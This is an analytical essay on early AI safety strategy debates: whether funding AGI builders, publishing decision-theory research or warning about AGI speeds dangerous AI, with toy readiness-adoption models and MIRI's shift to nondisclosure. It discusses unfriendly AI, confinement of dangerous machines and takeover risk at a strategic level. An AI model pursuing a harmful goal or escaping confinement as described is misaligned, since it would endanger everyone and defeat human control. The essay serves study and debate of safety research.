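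The argument depends on how much a safety theory would reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI ends in disaster 30 percent of the time if its makers have no theory and 5 percent of the time if they have one. A builder who finishes before the theory is ready then adds 25 percentage points to the risk. Someone who puts the first figure at 95 percent has 3.6 times as much reason to want the theory first, but someone who puts it at 30 percent should still give something up to get it. The first premise can therefore be weaker than it looks. AGI has to be substantially more dangerous without a theory than with one, but that can be true even if AGI without a theory would more often than not turn out well.

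Goertzel might have accepted the premise in that form. His agreement with Muehlhauser showed that he took the danger seriously. He was "a lot more worried" about malicious people turning early AGIs into weapons than about hard takeoffs, and he also saw a real risk that such people would hastily build a superhuman AI that then did harm on its own. He gave no figures, but someone with these views could easily put the risk at 10 or 20 percent. He disagreed with the Institute mainly about how to reduce the risk.

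### Serial work, parallel work and the value of delay

Goertzel thought that builders would have to discover the theory as they went along. He proposed that they start with early-stage AGIs such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and work towards a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. If he was right, delaying the builders also delays the theory, and a donor who withholds money from them does not improve safety.

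The plan depends on a period when AGIs are advanced enough to show researchers how a superhuman one would behave, but still too weak to do serious damage. Goertzel expected gradual progress, so he could count on this period being long. The Institute feared that one of the early systems would take off during it. Neither side had much evidence. But the plan's final step is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's belief that people would not halt technological progress voluntarily, because they would have to do so if the robot butlers turned out to be alarming.

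The Institute believed that people could work out much of the theory in advance, and that this would take a long time. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, explained why by distinguishing serial from parallel work. Serial work must be done in order because each step uses the result of the last, whereas different people can do parallel work at the same time. Ten translators can finish a ten-chapter book in roughly the time one of them needs for a chapter, but ten mathematicians cannot prove ten theorems at once if each proof relies on the previous theorem. More money can speed up parallel work by paying for more people, but serial work mostly needs more time.

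Yudkowsky thought the most likely reason for failing to get Friendly AI was that a theory of stable self-improvement required such a long chain of research. He expected Friendly AI to depend more on mathematics and insight. Unfriendly AI could more easily come from many people cobbling pieces together, and he still thought it benefited more from computing power. A richer world would spend more on both, but the extra people and computers would help unfriendly AI more. He therefore thought slower economic growth was good news, and he preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035. He had grown up believing growth was one of the best things there is, and he clearly disliked this conclusion. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, because the effect would be tiny and many ways of doing it would be risky.

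A later post, *A note about differential technological development*, illustrates serial work with a toy model in which making an AGI safe takes 1,000 person-years. Many people can share 900 of these, but the other 100 form four chains that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can complete the chains with a year to spare. If somebody brings AGI two years closer, the researchers finish a year too late, however many colleagues join them.

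A simpler argument for delay is that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and receives less effort, so it needs the extra time more. A commenter under *Existential risk and economic growth* attributes this argument to Wei Dai, another participant in these debates. It could hold even if both kinds of research could be divided equally well among many workers.

Yudkowsky's argument met considerable resistance from his readers. Paul Christiano, another researcher who worried about the long-term effects of AI, replied that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do more than it speeds up wars and accidents. A faster-growing world should therefore reach AGI with better institutions and after fewer disasters. He also found it strange to suppose that adding researchers to a field would reduce understanding of its subject. He wrote that nobody would argue that adding people to a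 dam project makes someone more likely to stumble on a way to build the dam before anyone understands it. Yudkowsky answered that faster growth gives the world fewer years to think before it faces the same decisions. He asked whether humanity would be in a better or worse position if the previous century's developments had taken ten fewer years, so that the date was 2003.

Other commenters questioned how serial the work was. One pointed out that institutions such as peer review already make naturally serial work more parallel. Another suspected that people tend to see their own research as serial and other people's as parallel because they know only their own in detail. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response from the same month, accepted the other assumptions but argued that economic progress makes work in a field less parallel, which would help Friendly AI. Little has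 been written about the claim that safety research is more serial than AI research. In 2020, a reader who found the idea intuitive but could not find an article explaining it posted the question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*. The answers included a link to Yudkowsky's post and an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the claim.

These objections weaken the case against economic growth more than the case against helping builders. Growth funds both AGI research and safety research, so Yudkowsky had to show that it helps unfriendly AI more. A grant to OpenCog mainly funds AGI research. The second premise then requires only that safety researchers have not finished their work and would use extra time well.

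The distinction between serial and parallel work still matters because it affects whether money can replace lost time. A donor who has sped up a builder by a year can make up for it by hiring more safety researchers if safety research is mostly parallel, but no amount of money will make up for it if the research is mostly serial.

### What would have happened anyway

Even if a builder's plans are dangerous, a donor's help may make no difference to them. The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happens when someone takes it and what would have happened otherwise. For the third premise, this is how much the help changes the date when AGI arrives.

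The Institute's 2008 grant to OpenCog, which was part of the project's first funding, is a good example. According to Goertzel, the relationship was "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground" and diminished substantially when Michael Vassar took over the Institute from Tyler Emerson. So the help probably had a large effect on OpenCog. But it would have no effect on the date of AGI if OpenCog never led to AGI and contributed nothing to a project that did, or if another donor would have stepped in.

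Builders also made the broader reply that someone else would build AGI anyway. Goertzel called it a "near-inevitable" technology and said progress would continue whatever he did with his career. But even if AGI is inevitable, helping a builder could make it arrive sooner. If a builder would reach AGI in 2040 with a grant and in 2043 without it, and his nearest rival would get there in 2041, the grant brings AGI forward by one year. With no rival, the difference would be three years, and if the rival were going to finish in 2039, there would be no difference. The reply is therefore strongest in a crowded field where several projects are close together. When only a few people are working seriously on the problem, as seemed to be the case with AGI around 2010, each project has fewer substitutes, though it may also be less likely to succeed.

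Goertzel could not rely heavily on this reply, because his own moral case for building AGI depends on the third premise as much as the Institute's case against helping him did. In the same post he complained that people who avoid creating beneficial AGI are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure the diseases of the old. That is true only if their work would make AGI arrive sooner.

Any one gift to an AGI builder will probably have very little effect. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty with his ideas for improving a country's economy, since he thought the chance of anyone adopting them because he had written about them was tiny. He was still somewhat reluctant to publish them, because he didn't want to attempt something that would make everyone worse off if it worked. The donor is in a similar position, since he presumably wants the project to succeed, and early success is what he should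 fear if the first two premises are true. But if the gift also brings a small chance of great good, he has to weigh that against the small chance of great harm.

One reason to turn a builder down does not depend on the third premise. A commenter under *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* observed that Friendly AI research was so small that a little more money, influence or intellectual power there could matter more than a much larger change in the rest of AI. If so, a donor should prefer to fund safety research even if his grant to a builder would be harmless. The same reasoning applies to skilled people's time, but not to help that takes almost no money or time, such as an introduction or a friendly conversation.

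### Readiness and adoption

The fourth premise compares the time that help costs with the safety it buys, and a simple model makes the comparison easier. Let readiness be the chance that a working safety theory exists before AGI does. Let adoption be the chance that the first successful builder uses the theory, given that it exists. A good outcome requires both, so

chance of a good outcome = readiness × adoption.

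The figures here are invented. Suppose readiness is 0.30 and adoption is 0.20. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, or 6 percent. Suppose also that each month sooner that AGI arrives lowers readiness by 0.002. Helping a builder brings AGI some months closer but may give safety advocates more influence and so raise adoption. The help makes no net difference if the product is still 0.06 afterwards.

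| Months lost | Readiness after the help | Adoption needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | 0.2013 |
| 12 | 0.276 | 0.2174 |
| 60 | 0.180 | 0.3333 |
| 120 | 0.060 | 1.0000 |

Help that shortens the time available by one month is worth giving if it raises adoption from 20 percent to anything above 20.13 percent. That change is too small to measure, and a few good conversations with the right builder might achieve it. Help that shortens the time by five years has to raise adoption above a third. If it shortens the time by ten years, even certain adoption of the theory would only restore the original chance of a good outcome.

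Differential technological development is therefore an argument about readiness, while the case for cooperation is about adoption. The Institute and Goertzel could both be right, the Institute that helping him used up time, and Goertzel that people who treated builders as murderers would have no influence over them. Knowing whether cooperation does change what builders do requires evidence that the model cannot provide.

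Because the two factors multiply, raising either one helps more when the other is large. A lost month reduces the chance of a good outcome by 0.0004 with adoption at 0.20, and by 0.0016 with adoption at 0.80. Someone who expects builders to ignore the theory should therefore worry less about time and more about influence, since a finished theory helps only if builders use it. If the theory is hopeless, there is little reason to care about either. The Institute's plan to build the AI itself was partly a way to avoid the adoption problem, because it would surely use its own theory, but this would help only if it finished first.

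A builder's small chance of success makes the decision whether to help him less important, but it doesn't favour either side. Suppose a builder has a 5 percent chance of being first, and a grant would speed up his project, and no other, by a year. The grant brings AGI closer only if he finishes first, but his goodwill towards safety advocates is also useful only then. The 5 percent therefore reduces the harm and the benefit equally, and adoption must still reach 0.2174 for the benefit to equal the harm.

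Publishing a useful idea, unlike funding one builder, speeds up everyone. If the idea brings every builder forward by a month but only this builder feels grateful, his own adoption has to rise from 0.20 to about 0.227 to compensate for the time lost with all the others. If a grant saved only him a month, it would have to rise to 0.2013. The published idea requires a gain about 20 times as large, so on these figures advocates should be much more reluctant to give away technical ideas than to fund one builder.

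### The cost of waiting, and what the model leaves out

So far the model assumes that any AGI built without the theory is a disaster. Relaxing this assumption does not change the break-even figures. If AGI without the theory turns out well with probability *g*, the chance of a good outcome becomes *g* + (1 − *g*) × readiness × adoption, and helping still breaks even when it leaves the product of readiness and adoption unchanged. Someone who thinks unguided AGI has a 70 percent chance of going well should therefore make the same trade between time and influence as someone who thinks it has no chance. This is another reason the argument does not need a claim as strong as the Scary Idea.

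The size of the risk does matter if waiting also does harm, as Goertzel insisted it did. Around 2012 there were roughly 7 billion people, and about 55 million died each year, or 4.6 million a month. Suppose, as an assumption very favorable to AGI, that a good outcome would end all deaths and a bad one would kill everybody. If unguided AGI is always fatal, a month's delay raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.0004, which saves 2.8 million lives on average. The delay loses only about 275,000 lives on average, because AGI would have had just a 6 percent chance of saving the people who die that month, so waiting is clearly better.

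If unguided AGI goes well 70 percent of the time, the same delay saves about 840,000 lives and loses about 3.3 million. On these figures, waiting saves more living people than it loses only if the risk without a theory is above roughly 64 percent. So someone who cares only about living people and thinks the risk is 30 percent has a reasonable case for Goertzel's hurry. The case largely disappears for someone who also counts future generations, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing and a month's wait would prevent hardly any. For such a person, a risk well below 64 percent is enough to justify waiting.

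The model also simplifies in ways that could change the answer. It treats the theory as either existing or not, although a partial theory might prevent some disasters. It also treats every lost month as equally harmful. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* thought the most important period was from when people understand roughly what will lead to AGI until strong superintelligence arrives. On that view, losing a month in 2010 might matter much less than losing one at the end. The difference would be smaller for a researcher whose work depends on many steps that must be done in order.

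Readiness and adoption are also not independent. Builders are more likely to adopt a theory that is clear and easy to use, and researchers who know builders well may write a more useful one. Safety research may also speed up AGI through spillover, so work meant to raise readiness can reduce the time left to achieve it. Helping builders may also change which one finishes first, which is good or bad depending on whether the new winner is more or less likely than its rivals to use the theory.

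The most serious simplification is to assume that less time always means less readiness. If the theory has to come from experiments on early AGIs, as Goertzel believed, then helping to build those systems sooner could increase readiness. A donor who agreed with him would not have to weigh lost time against influence over the builder, and could support the builder on safety grounds alone, provided the early systems stayed weak enough to study.

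## Whether safety insights speed up dangerous AI

Some of the theory needed to build a Friendly AI would also help someone build an unfriendly one. This was an awkward problem for the Singularity Institute, because if careless builders could also use its ideas, its own research might not qualify as differential intellectual progress.

### How a careless builder could use a safety theory

Before a self-modifying AI switches to a new version of itself, it has to establish that the new version will serve its present goals, and the most reliable way is to prove it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this difficult. It implies, roughly, that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the AI has trouble proving that a successor using the same rules will reason correctly. Yudkowsky argued that existing decision theories (formal accounts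 of how an agent should choose) can't handle this problem and that a self-modifying AI needs a new one.

A theory of how a machine can improve itself reliably while keeping its goals would not specify what those goals should be. A builder who had given a machine a bad goal could use the theory to preserve that goal through every revision. Without the theory, the machine might fail at an early revision, before it became dangerous.

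Research on how machines make ordinary choices could also help a dangerous AI. In one puzzle studied by people around the Institute, a machine must take either $5 or $10. From the premise that it always takes the larger sum, it infers that if it took the $5, then $5 would have to be more than $10. It therefore takes the $5. A Friendly AI should not reason this way, but a correction would work equally well in a machine whose goal was to turn the solar system into a calculator.

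Muehlhauser divided his list of open problems into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. He wrote that most of the work on safe architectures would bring both Friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. He thought people had to do this work anyway, because without it they could build only an unfriendly AI.

Publishing solutions to problems that all AGI projects share favors unfriendly AI, because building it requires solving fewer problems in total. Suppose that any AGI requires solutions to ten problems and a Friendly AI requires those plus ten more about its goals. If researchers publish solutions to five of the shared problems, a careless builder has half of the solutions they need, while a careful builder has a quarter.

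How much the careless builder gains also depends on whether a lack of theory was holding him back. One participant in the Institute's online discussions saw a real possibility that nobody could engineer AGI without first solving self-reference and logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical statements that one hasn't had time to prove). In that case, safety researchers who solved these problems would remove an obstacle that protected everybody. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of an October 2013 meeting, Muehlhauser instead thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which would look very different from a system designed for safety from the beginning.

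A builder on that route has little use for a theory of self-reference, so the theory would do little to speed him up. He would also find it hard to use the theory to make his machine safe. Yudkowsky said at the same meeting that he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project 30 years later with results that would make its AI safe. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher advising Karnofsky, was more optimistic. He thought that the more technical work safety researchers did, the later in the design process builders could add safety. Research of that kind would do little to speed up a builder, because he wouldn't need it to build his machine, but he could still use it to make the machine safer.

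### Wei Dai stops working on decision theory

Wei Dai had a personal stake in the question because he had proposed updateless decision theory, one of the theories the Institute's circle hoped to develop for Friendly AI. An early part of the argument took place on LessWrong, the community's discussion site, in the comments on Muehlhauser's *Open Problems*, a post about publicly defining the questions of Friendly AI research. A commenter who was apparently Dai asked whether the Institute was giving up its traditional secrecy. He said the Manhattan Project would surely never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser replied that he planned to publish problem definitions that decreased existential risk and hoped to avoid publishing any that increased it. When the commenter pressed him, Muehlhauser said he had no more substantive answer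 yet and knew of no change in strategy.

The main exchange followed in early 2012, in the comments on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, which discussed a short report on a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. The workshop's tentative conclusion was that humanity should not accelerate whole brain emulation, largely because that would bring superintelligence sooner. Dai asked whether the same argument applied to AI that people design from scratch, and Muehlhauser confirmed that it did. Dai thought the Institute was making an exception for topics such as decision theory, and he was skeptical of it. He said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. The only safe topics he could see within Friendly AI were ethics and metaphilosophy, the study of how people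 do philosophy and whether they do it well. He added that these were "not really things you can throw resources at".

Dai thought that even a complete decision theory would leave so many other problems that people had only a tiny chance of building a Friendly AI, unless they first developed whole brain emulation or some way of making humans more intelligent. He therefore considered work on decision theory harmful if it made unfriendly AI even slightly more likely to arrive before those technologies. He wanted to pause the work until they had arrived or were close, or until designing an AI turned out to be so much easier than developing them that there was no alternative.

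Vladimir Nesov, who also worked on decision theory, replied that nobody could separate it from the theory of Friendly AI, and that everyone would lose automatically if people stopped developing Friendly AI theory. He also doubted that a few people's restraint would make much difference, since many others might still contribute to unfriendly AI. Dai answered that their group seemed to be a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI. He thought AIXI, for example, might fail because of its faulty decision theory, and said that the people trying to make it practical didn't seem to realize this. Dai's reply is convincing, but it matters only if builders need a correct decision theory, and a builder assembling a kluge might not.

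They also disagreed about how much emulation would help. Nesov granted that emulated researchers might be able to spend thousands of subjective years on Friendly AI, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years before emulation. But AGI builders would gain the same extra time, and he saw no reason to expect the cautious side to control most of the emulations. Dai thought the later race would be fairer because Friendly AI is much harder than AGI. Friendly AI researchers would need a large advantage to win before emulation, whereas a small lead in emulation might be enough. Whoever dominated emulation would have little reason to rush into AGI and could take time to think. Nesov replied that such people might rush out of "natural stupidity", and that this was a reason to develop enough theory beforehand to make deliberate delay respectable.

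### The 95 and 97 percent estimates

In a related discussion, Nesov summarized his reply to Dai and put numbers on it. He accepted that research on Friendly AI might raise the risk of unfriendly AI within any given number of years. But he argued that it also lowered the risk of never solving Friendly AI, which he remembered putting at something like 95 percent if people researched the problem before emulation and 97 percent if they didn't. The comment is attributed to Nesov here because it makes the same argument he was making to Dai, who referred to him by name, and because another commenter credited the reasoning to him.

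These figures mean that early research raises the chance of eventual success from 3 percent to 5 percent, a small absolute gain that still makes success two-thirds more likely. Nesov thought this gain could justify more danger in the near term because a world that has avoided catastrophe so far can still suffer one later, while a working Friendly AI would keep the world safe. If catastrophe is bound to happen eventually without a Friendly AI, bringing it forward by ten years does not make it more likely, though losing those years would matter a great deal to the people who would have lived through them.

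Dai agreed that the eventual chance of success was what counted, but objected that Nesov was considering only one way to succeed. A calculation shows how their assumptions lead to different advice. Let *a* be the chance that Friendly AI arrives before emulation or greatly enhanced humans, and let *u* be the chance that unfriendly AI does. Let *w* be the chance of eventual success if neither has arrived by then.

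chance of eventual success = *a* + (1 − *a* − *u*) × *w*

Suppose that *a* is zero and *u* is 40 percent without early research, and that early research raises *a* to 2.5 percent and *u* to 47.5 percent. Early research would then add three times as much danger as direct success.

| Chance of success later (*w*) | Without early research | With early research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 25% | 15% | 15% |
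| 30% | 18% | 17.5% |

The first row reproduces Nesov's figures. When later success is unlikely, endangering it loses little, and even a small chance of success now is valuable. When the chance of later success is above 25 percent, the same research does more harm than good. Nesov more or less recognized this during the exchange, guessing that Dai saw a better chance of winning the "second round", after emulation or enhancement. He agreed that it would then be right to sacrifice the first round for the second, but he saw only a tiny chance in either. So two people could agree about how much decision theory helps unfriendly AI and still disagree about whether to work on it.

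None of the numbers deserve much confidence. Nesov was recalling rough guesses that differed by two percentage points, so the real difference could easily be zero or negative. The workshop's report gave about a 14 percent chance of a good outcome if designed AI, Friendly or not, came before emulation. Dai noticed that he and Nesov were much more pessimistic and wondered whether they should change their minds or whether the workshop participants had counted partial successes.

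Dai also had two worries that did not depend on estimates: that it was hard to tell beforehand whether a problem was safe, and hard to stop once research had momentum. He was having trouble getting even himself to stop working on decision theory. The problems were also connected. Working out what humanity would want on reflection requires understanding what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty. A community that starts with harmless questions will tend to move on to dangerous ones, and newcomers attracted by its publications may be less careful than its founders.

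Muehlhauser said that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points, and that Yudkowsky seemed set on a small, closed, "basement-style" team. Dai asked why the Institute was then supporting research associates who could publish openly. Muehlhauser answered that open work had benefits as well as costs. Nesov suggested that there was a best time to stop encouraging open research, and that it had not come yet because the existing theory amounted to nothing. He argued that an open start would help a later closed project judge when it was ready, and would attract talented young mathematicians. Dai thought that open research would build momentum, so people would have to stop it well before the closed project began. Another commenter, who admitted to reacting emotionally, wanted all such research to halt until Dai and others with reservations were satisfied.

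Nesov's timing seems reasonable if people can recognize the right moment to close. Dai's experience is some evidence that they can't, or that they would carry on anyway.

### Which research is separable

Researchers can reduce spillover by choosing topics that help Friendly AI and are of little use to anyone else. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Institute, described a plan to develop theory before code and start with the problems that contribute most to Friendly AI and least to AGI in general. The table lists the main topics roughly from most to least separable.

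| Topic | Use in making AI safe | Use to a careless builder |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and metaphilosophy | Deciding what a good goal would be | Almost none |
| Economic models of an intelligence explosion | Planning for how fast it might happen | Little |
| Confinement | Limiting what a dangerous machine can do | He can run a stronger machine with less fear |
| Inferring what people want | Giving a machine human goals | He can give a machine more useful tasks |
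| Ideal prediction | Giving a safe machine an accurate picture of the world | His machine gets the same picture |
| Decision theory, logical uncertainty and stable goals | Keeping a self-improving machine reliable | His machine becomes reliable too, with whatever goal it has |

One disadvantage of topics near the top is that solving them alone would not produce a Friendly AI. A perfect theory of ethics would not help if nobody could make a machine follow it. Research at the bottom of the table would still be necessary eventually, so separability mainly helps people decide what to do first and what to publish.

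People also disagreed about where particular topics belong. In June 2012, Muehlhauser's *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* listed several problems that he considered safe to explain in public. They included working out utility functions from realistic models of how people decide, modeling how fast an AI would improve itself, and improving Solomonoff induction in two ways. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every explanation a computer could run and favors the shorter ones. One of the improvements was to make it work for a reasoner that is part of the world it is predicting.

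The Solomonoff problems are surprising on a list of safe topics, because better prediction is useful to a machine whatever its goal. Muehlhauser's earlier list of open problems had put improvements to Solomonoff induction under safe architectures, and warned that most work in that category would make unfriendly AI easier to build. He may have thought these problems were exceptions, or too far from practical use to matter. He did not explain the choice, so outsiders could not tell what test he was using.

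A hostile commenter on the proposal attacked an item that looks safer. He argued that mathematically defining a utility function about real things in the world would be a step towards a "robot apocalypse". He thought existing programs were safe because they maximized abstract functions and had no goals about the world. He didn't expect anyone to succeed in writing such a definition, or any competent person to be foolish enough to use it. His objection is still a good one, because safety researchers wanted that kind of utility function to describe human goals, and the same method could describe a factory's output.

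### The secrecy of 2012 and its costs

In the same Institute proposal, Muehlhauser wrote that much of the technical research agenda should stay secret for the same reasons one might keep secret the DNA of a synthesized supervirus, but that a broad research community could work on the rest. He estimated that a document explaining the part that was safe to share would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors.

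The comparison is too strong, because the DNA sequence of a virus is a complete recipe that requires only a laboratory, while an improved decision theory still leaves someone a long way from building an AGI. But publication is irreversible in both cases, so it made sense for the Institute to wait if it was unsure how much closer a result would bring others to AGI.

However, secrecy would have made mistakes harder to find. Dai told Shulman he feared that someone would prove an AI design safe and that the proof, or its definition of safety, would turn out to be wrong. He said this often happens to security proofs in cryptography, despite decades of work on how to do them, and he expected proofs of Friendliness to be considerably more error-prone. A closed team has fewer people to notice such an error. The public list got useful criticism almost at once. Commenters questioned whether one problem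 was the right one to solve and thought another was no longer a major open problem.

Secrecy also made it harder to recruit researchers. Shulman blamed recruiting problems and secrecy for the shortage of visible technical work, and said Yudkowsky was reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building AGI. Dai said Yudkowsky's years of blogging had apparently not produced one full-time Friendly AI researcher for the Institute. By contrast, the public discussions of decision theory had made progress and created a group of interested people, some of whom became the Institute's research associates. According to Shulman, the philosopher David Chalmers thought the decision theory was a major advance and was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to communicate it to academics.

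Finally, secrecy kept outsiders from judging whether there was anything to hide. Goertzel, who had never been shown a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea, had good reason to doubt that the Institute had important hidden results. A critic said that essentially no academics believed high-quality research was happening there, though Shulman named several who had found its work helpful. A later commenter on Muehlhauser's proposal said the secrecy made him uncomfortable, and asked whether MIRI had changed its policy, whether it could show this with formerly censored material, and whether he could donate to a similar organization that censored less.

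Secrecy does harm mainly by leaving people less prepared for AGI, as it would if it delayed a safety theory by several years while preventing only a few weeks' progress towards AGI. Secrecy makes more sense for a result that is close to practical use, but the Institute had no such results that it was willing to show.

### From open publishing to nondisclosure

In practice, MIRI was more open than the comparison with a virus suggests. According to Timelines, MIRI turned from public outreach towards Friendly AI mathematics in 2013. That October, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he would next describe several open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook. Christiano was preparing a journal article on a result from a November 2012 workshop about probability and mathematical logic, and had just presented it at Harvard. This work was close to the subjects Dai had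 thought too dangerous to pursue.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons for the change: nobody else was making technical progress, technical work attracted more able researchers than strategy did, and academics received it better. Progress, recruitment and academic approval would all be difficult to achieve in secret. The next year, MIRI published a technical report, *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which urged caution about superhuman AI while setting out problems for other people to work on. MIRI still took some precautions in this period. Before it released logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, its researchers tried to make sure the result wasn't dangerous. Salamon described the effort as paranoid.

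In March 2018, MIRI was still publicly forecasting its progress in different research areas, in *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). That November, executive director Nate Soares (2018) announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that most of MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. The policy covered most of a new programme, begun in 2017, which looked for ways of building AI that would be easier to understand and direct than existing machine learning methods.

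Soares explained the danger by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. If a quantity lies between 3.9 and 4.1, interval arithmetic can guarantee that its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. It doesn't speed up the calculation, so someone who invented it for safety could publish it without helping anyone build a faster machine. A programmer can also write an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought that a successful theory of safe AI might resemble either one. Since he couldn't tell which in advance, he favored delay, possibly a very long one.

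He acknowledged that the second possibility mattered less if existing deep learning was already close to producing AGI, because MIRI's theory would then have little time to influence capabilities, and its main effect would be to help make those systems safe directly. But he did not want a policy that was safe only in that case, because people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive.

Soares also had reasons for privacy besides spillover. He reported that researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea tended to avoid having it, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew the results would stay private. He expected explaining half-finished ideas to take a lot of time and benefit few readers. These are reasons to keep research private for a while even if it is perfectly safe. The evidence for the gain in productivity was the researchers'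 own reports, which may partly reflect how pleasant they found the closed retreats.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get outside feedback and persuade donors, and it would lose some opportunities to help researchers elsewhere. He thought MIRI could cope with these drawbacks because it had more money than before and other groups had taken over much of the outreach. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up research significantly.

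Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the programme had "largely failed". Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus, partly because it was progressing too slowly for the time they thought remained. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million that year, including on other research and on relocating staff during the pandemic.

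The failure counts against Soares's prediction of a significant speed-up, but it doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, since ambitious research often fails in public too. Because the details remained private, outside researchers could not work out which of his three explanations was right, or avoid repeating the attempt. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion called the earlier work on the foundations of agency, much of which MIRI had published, a "slam dunk". The employee thought a large research push around 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This is one insider's judgement of very different projects, so it is weak evidence about publication itself.

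### Whether the theory made AI more capable

No gain in AI capability has clearly come from the Institute's theory. Soares wrote in 2018 that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction or functional decision theory, a later relative of Dai's theory, and that nobody had intended them to. The theories were meant to make researchers less confused. Soares had no obvious reason to understate the influence of his organization's work, though he was also arguing that other people would lose little if the Institute withheld such work.

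Since then, AI has become more capable mainly through training large neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. These networks look much more like Muehlhauser's kluge than like an agent that proves theorems about its successors. This suggests that Dai overestimated the danger of decision theory, although his caution was reasonable in 2012, when nobody knew which approach would work. Decision theory may still have had some influence that went unnoticed. If it resembles probability theory in the way Soares suggests, its effects could take decades to appear and would be hard to trace to a particular paper.

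The apparent lack of spillover is only partly good news for the Institute. Builders did not need its theory to make their systems more capable, and for much the same reason they could not readily use it to make them safe. In the earlier model's terms, publishing the theory probably reduced readiness only slightly, but it also did little to increase adoption.

The best-known later dispute about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has been much more useful to builders. People compare an AI system's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the system to produce answers that this program rates highly. Christiano, Legg and several colleagues developed an influential version in 2017, and Christiano regarded it as a step towards making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the technique to make its language models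 follow instructions, and then in ChatGPT. Some safety advocates think that this hastened AGI by making the models easier to sell. Christiano has defended the research, arguing that other methods could have achieved much of the same commercial benefit and that safety researchers needed to try the simple approach before harder ones. It is therefore much clearer that the technique improved AI systems than that AGI will arrive sooner because of it. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about research priorities, had a similar worry about work on predicting new AI capabilities. The respondent feared that it might advance dual-use capabilities, those with both harmful and beneficial uses, enough to offset its benefits for safety.

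## Whether warning about AGI attracts people to build it

Safety researchers can keep a theorem to themselves, but a warning about AGI only works if people hear it. The warning can help AGI builders even if it contains no technical ideas. Someone who learns that AGI is possible, that it may arrive within decades and that it will decide the future has a reason to try building it, even without knowing how. Unlike technical spillover, which gives builders better methods, publicity increases the number of people who want to build AGI or fund those who do.

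The Singularity Institute's attempts at secrecy did not reduce the risk that its warnings would attract people to build AGI. The institute could withhold a result about decision theory and still persuade an investor that AGI was the most important technology in the world.

### Believing half of a warning

A warning about AGI combines several claims, and listeners can accept some without accepting the rest. An ambitious person may agree that AGI is possible and that whoever builds it first will have enormous power, but doubt that it would kill everyone, or think that he would be careful enough to prevent that. He then has a stronger motive to build AGI than he had before he heard the warning.

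A warning can therefore do harm even if it persuades almost everyone who hears it. If 10,000 capable people learn from it that AGI is feasible, and 99 percent of them also conclude that nobody should build it yet, 100 potential builders remain. Around 2010, only a few people were working seriously on AGI, so even a handful of these 100 would have been a large addition. They would also have been the people least concerned about the danger after hearing the warning.

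In the same 2002 paper that proposed differential technological development, Bostrom called for more research on existential risks and for more public awareness so that people could debate countermeasures (section 9.1). He complained that scholars had done more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on these risks. In section 9.3 he added that the public should consider the case for preemptive action well in advance, because democracies would otherwise find it hard to act before a disaster showed them what was at stake.

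These requests are in tension with the aim of slowing dangerous technologies, because a few of the people who learn what a self-copying robot could do will want one. Bostrom also knew that foreseeing a danger may not prevent it. He pointed out that people had predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

In 2002, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to be developed early, so he had little reason to worry that warning about it would attract builders. Attracting builders became a serious problem only when the Institute decided that AGI should wait for a safety theory but kept publicizing AGI.

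### What people feared before 2013

The clearest recorded fears from this period concern governments. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed a dispute between authors who wanted regulation to slow AI down and enthusiasts who replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined where this comparison fails.

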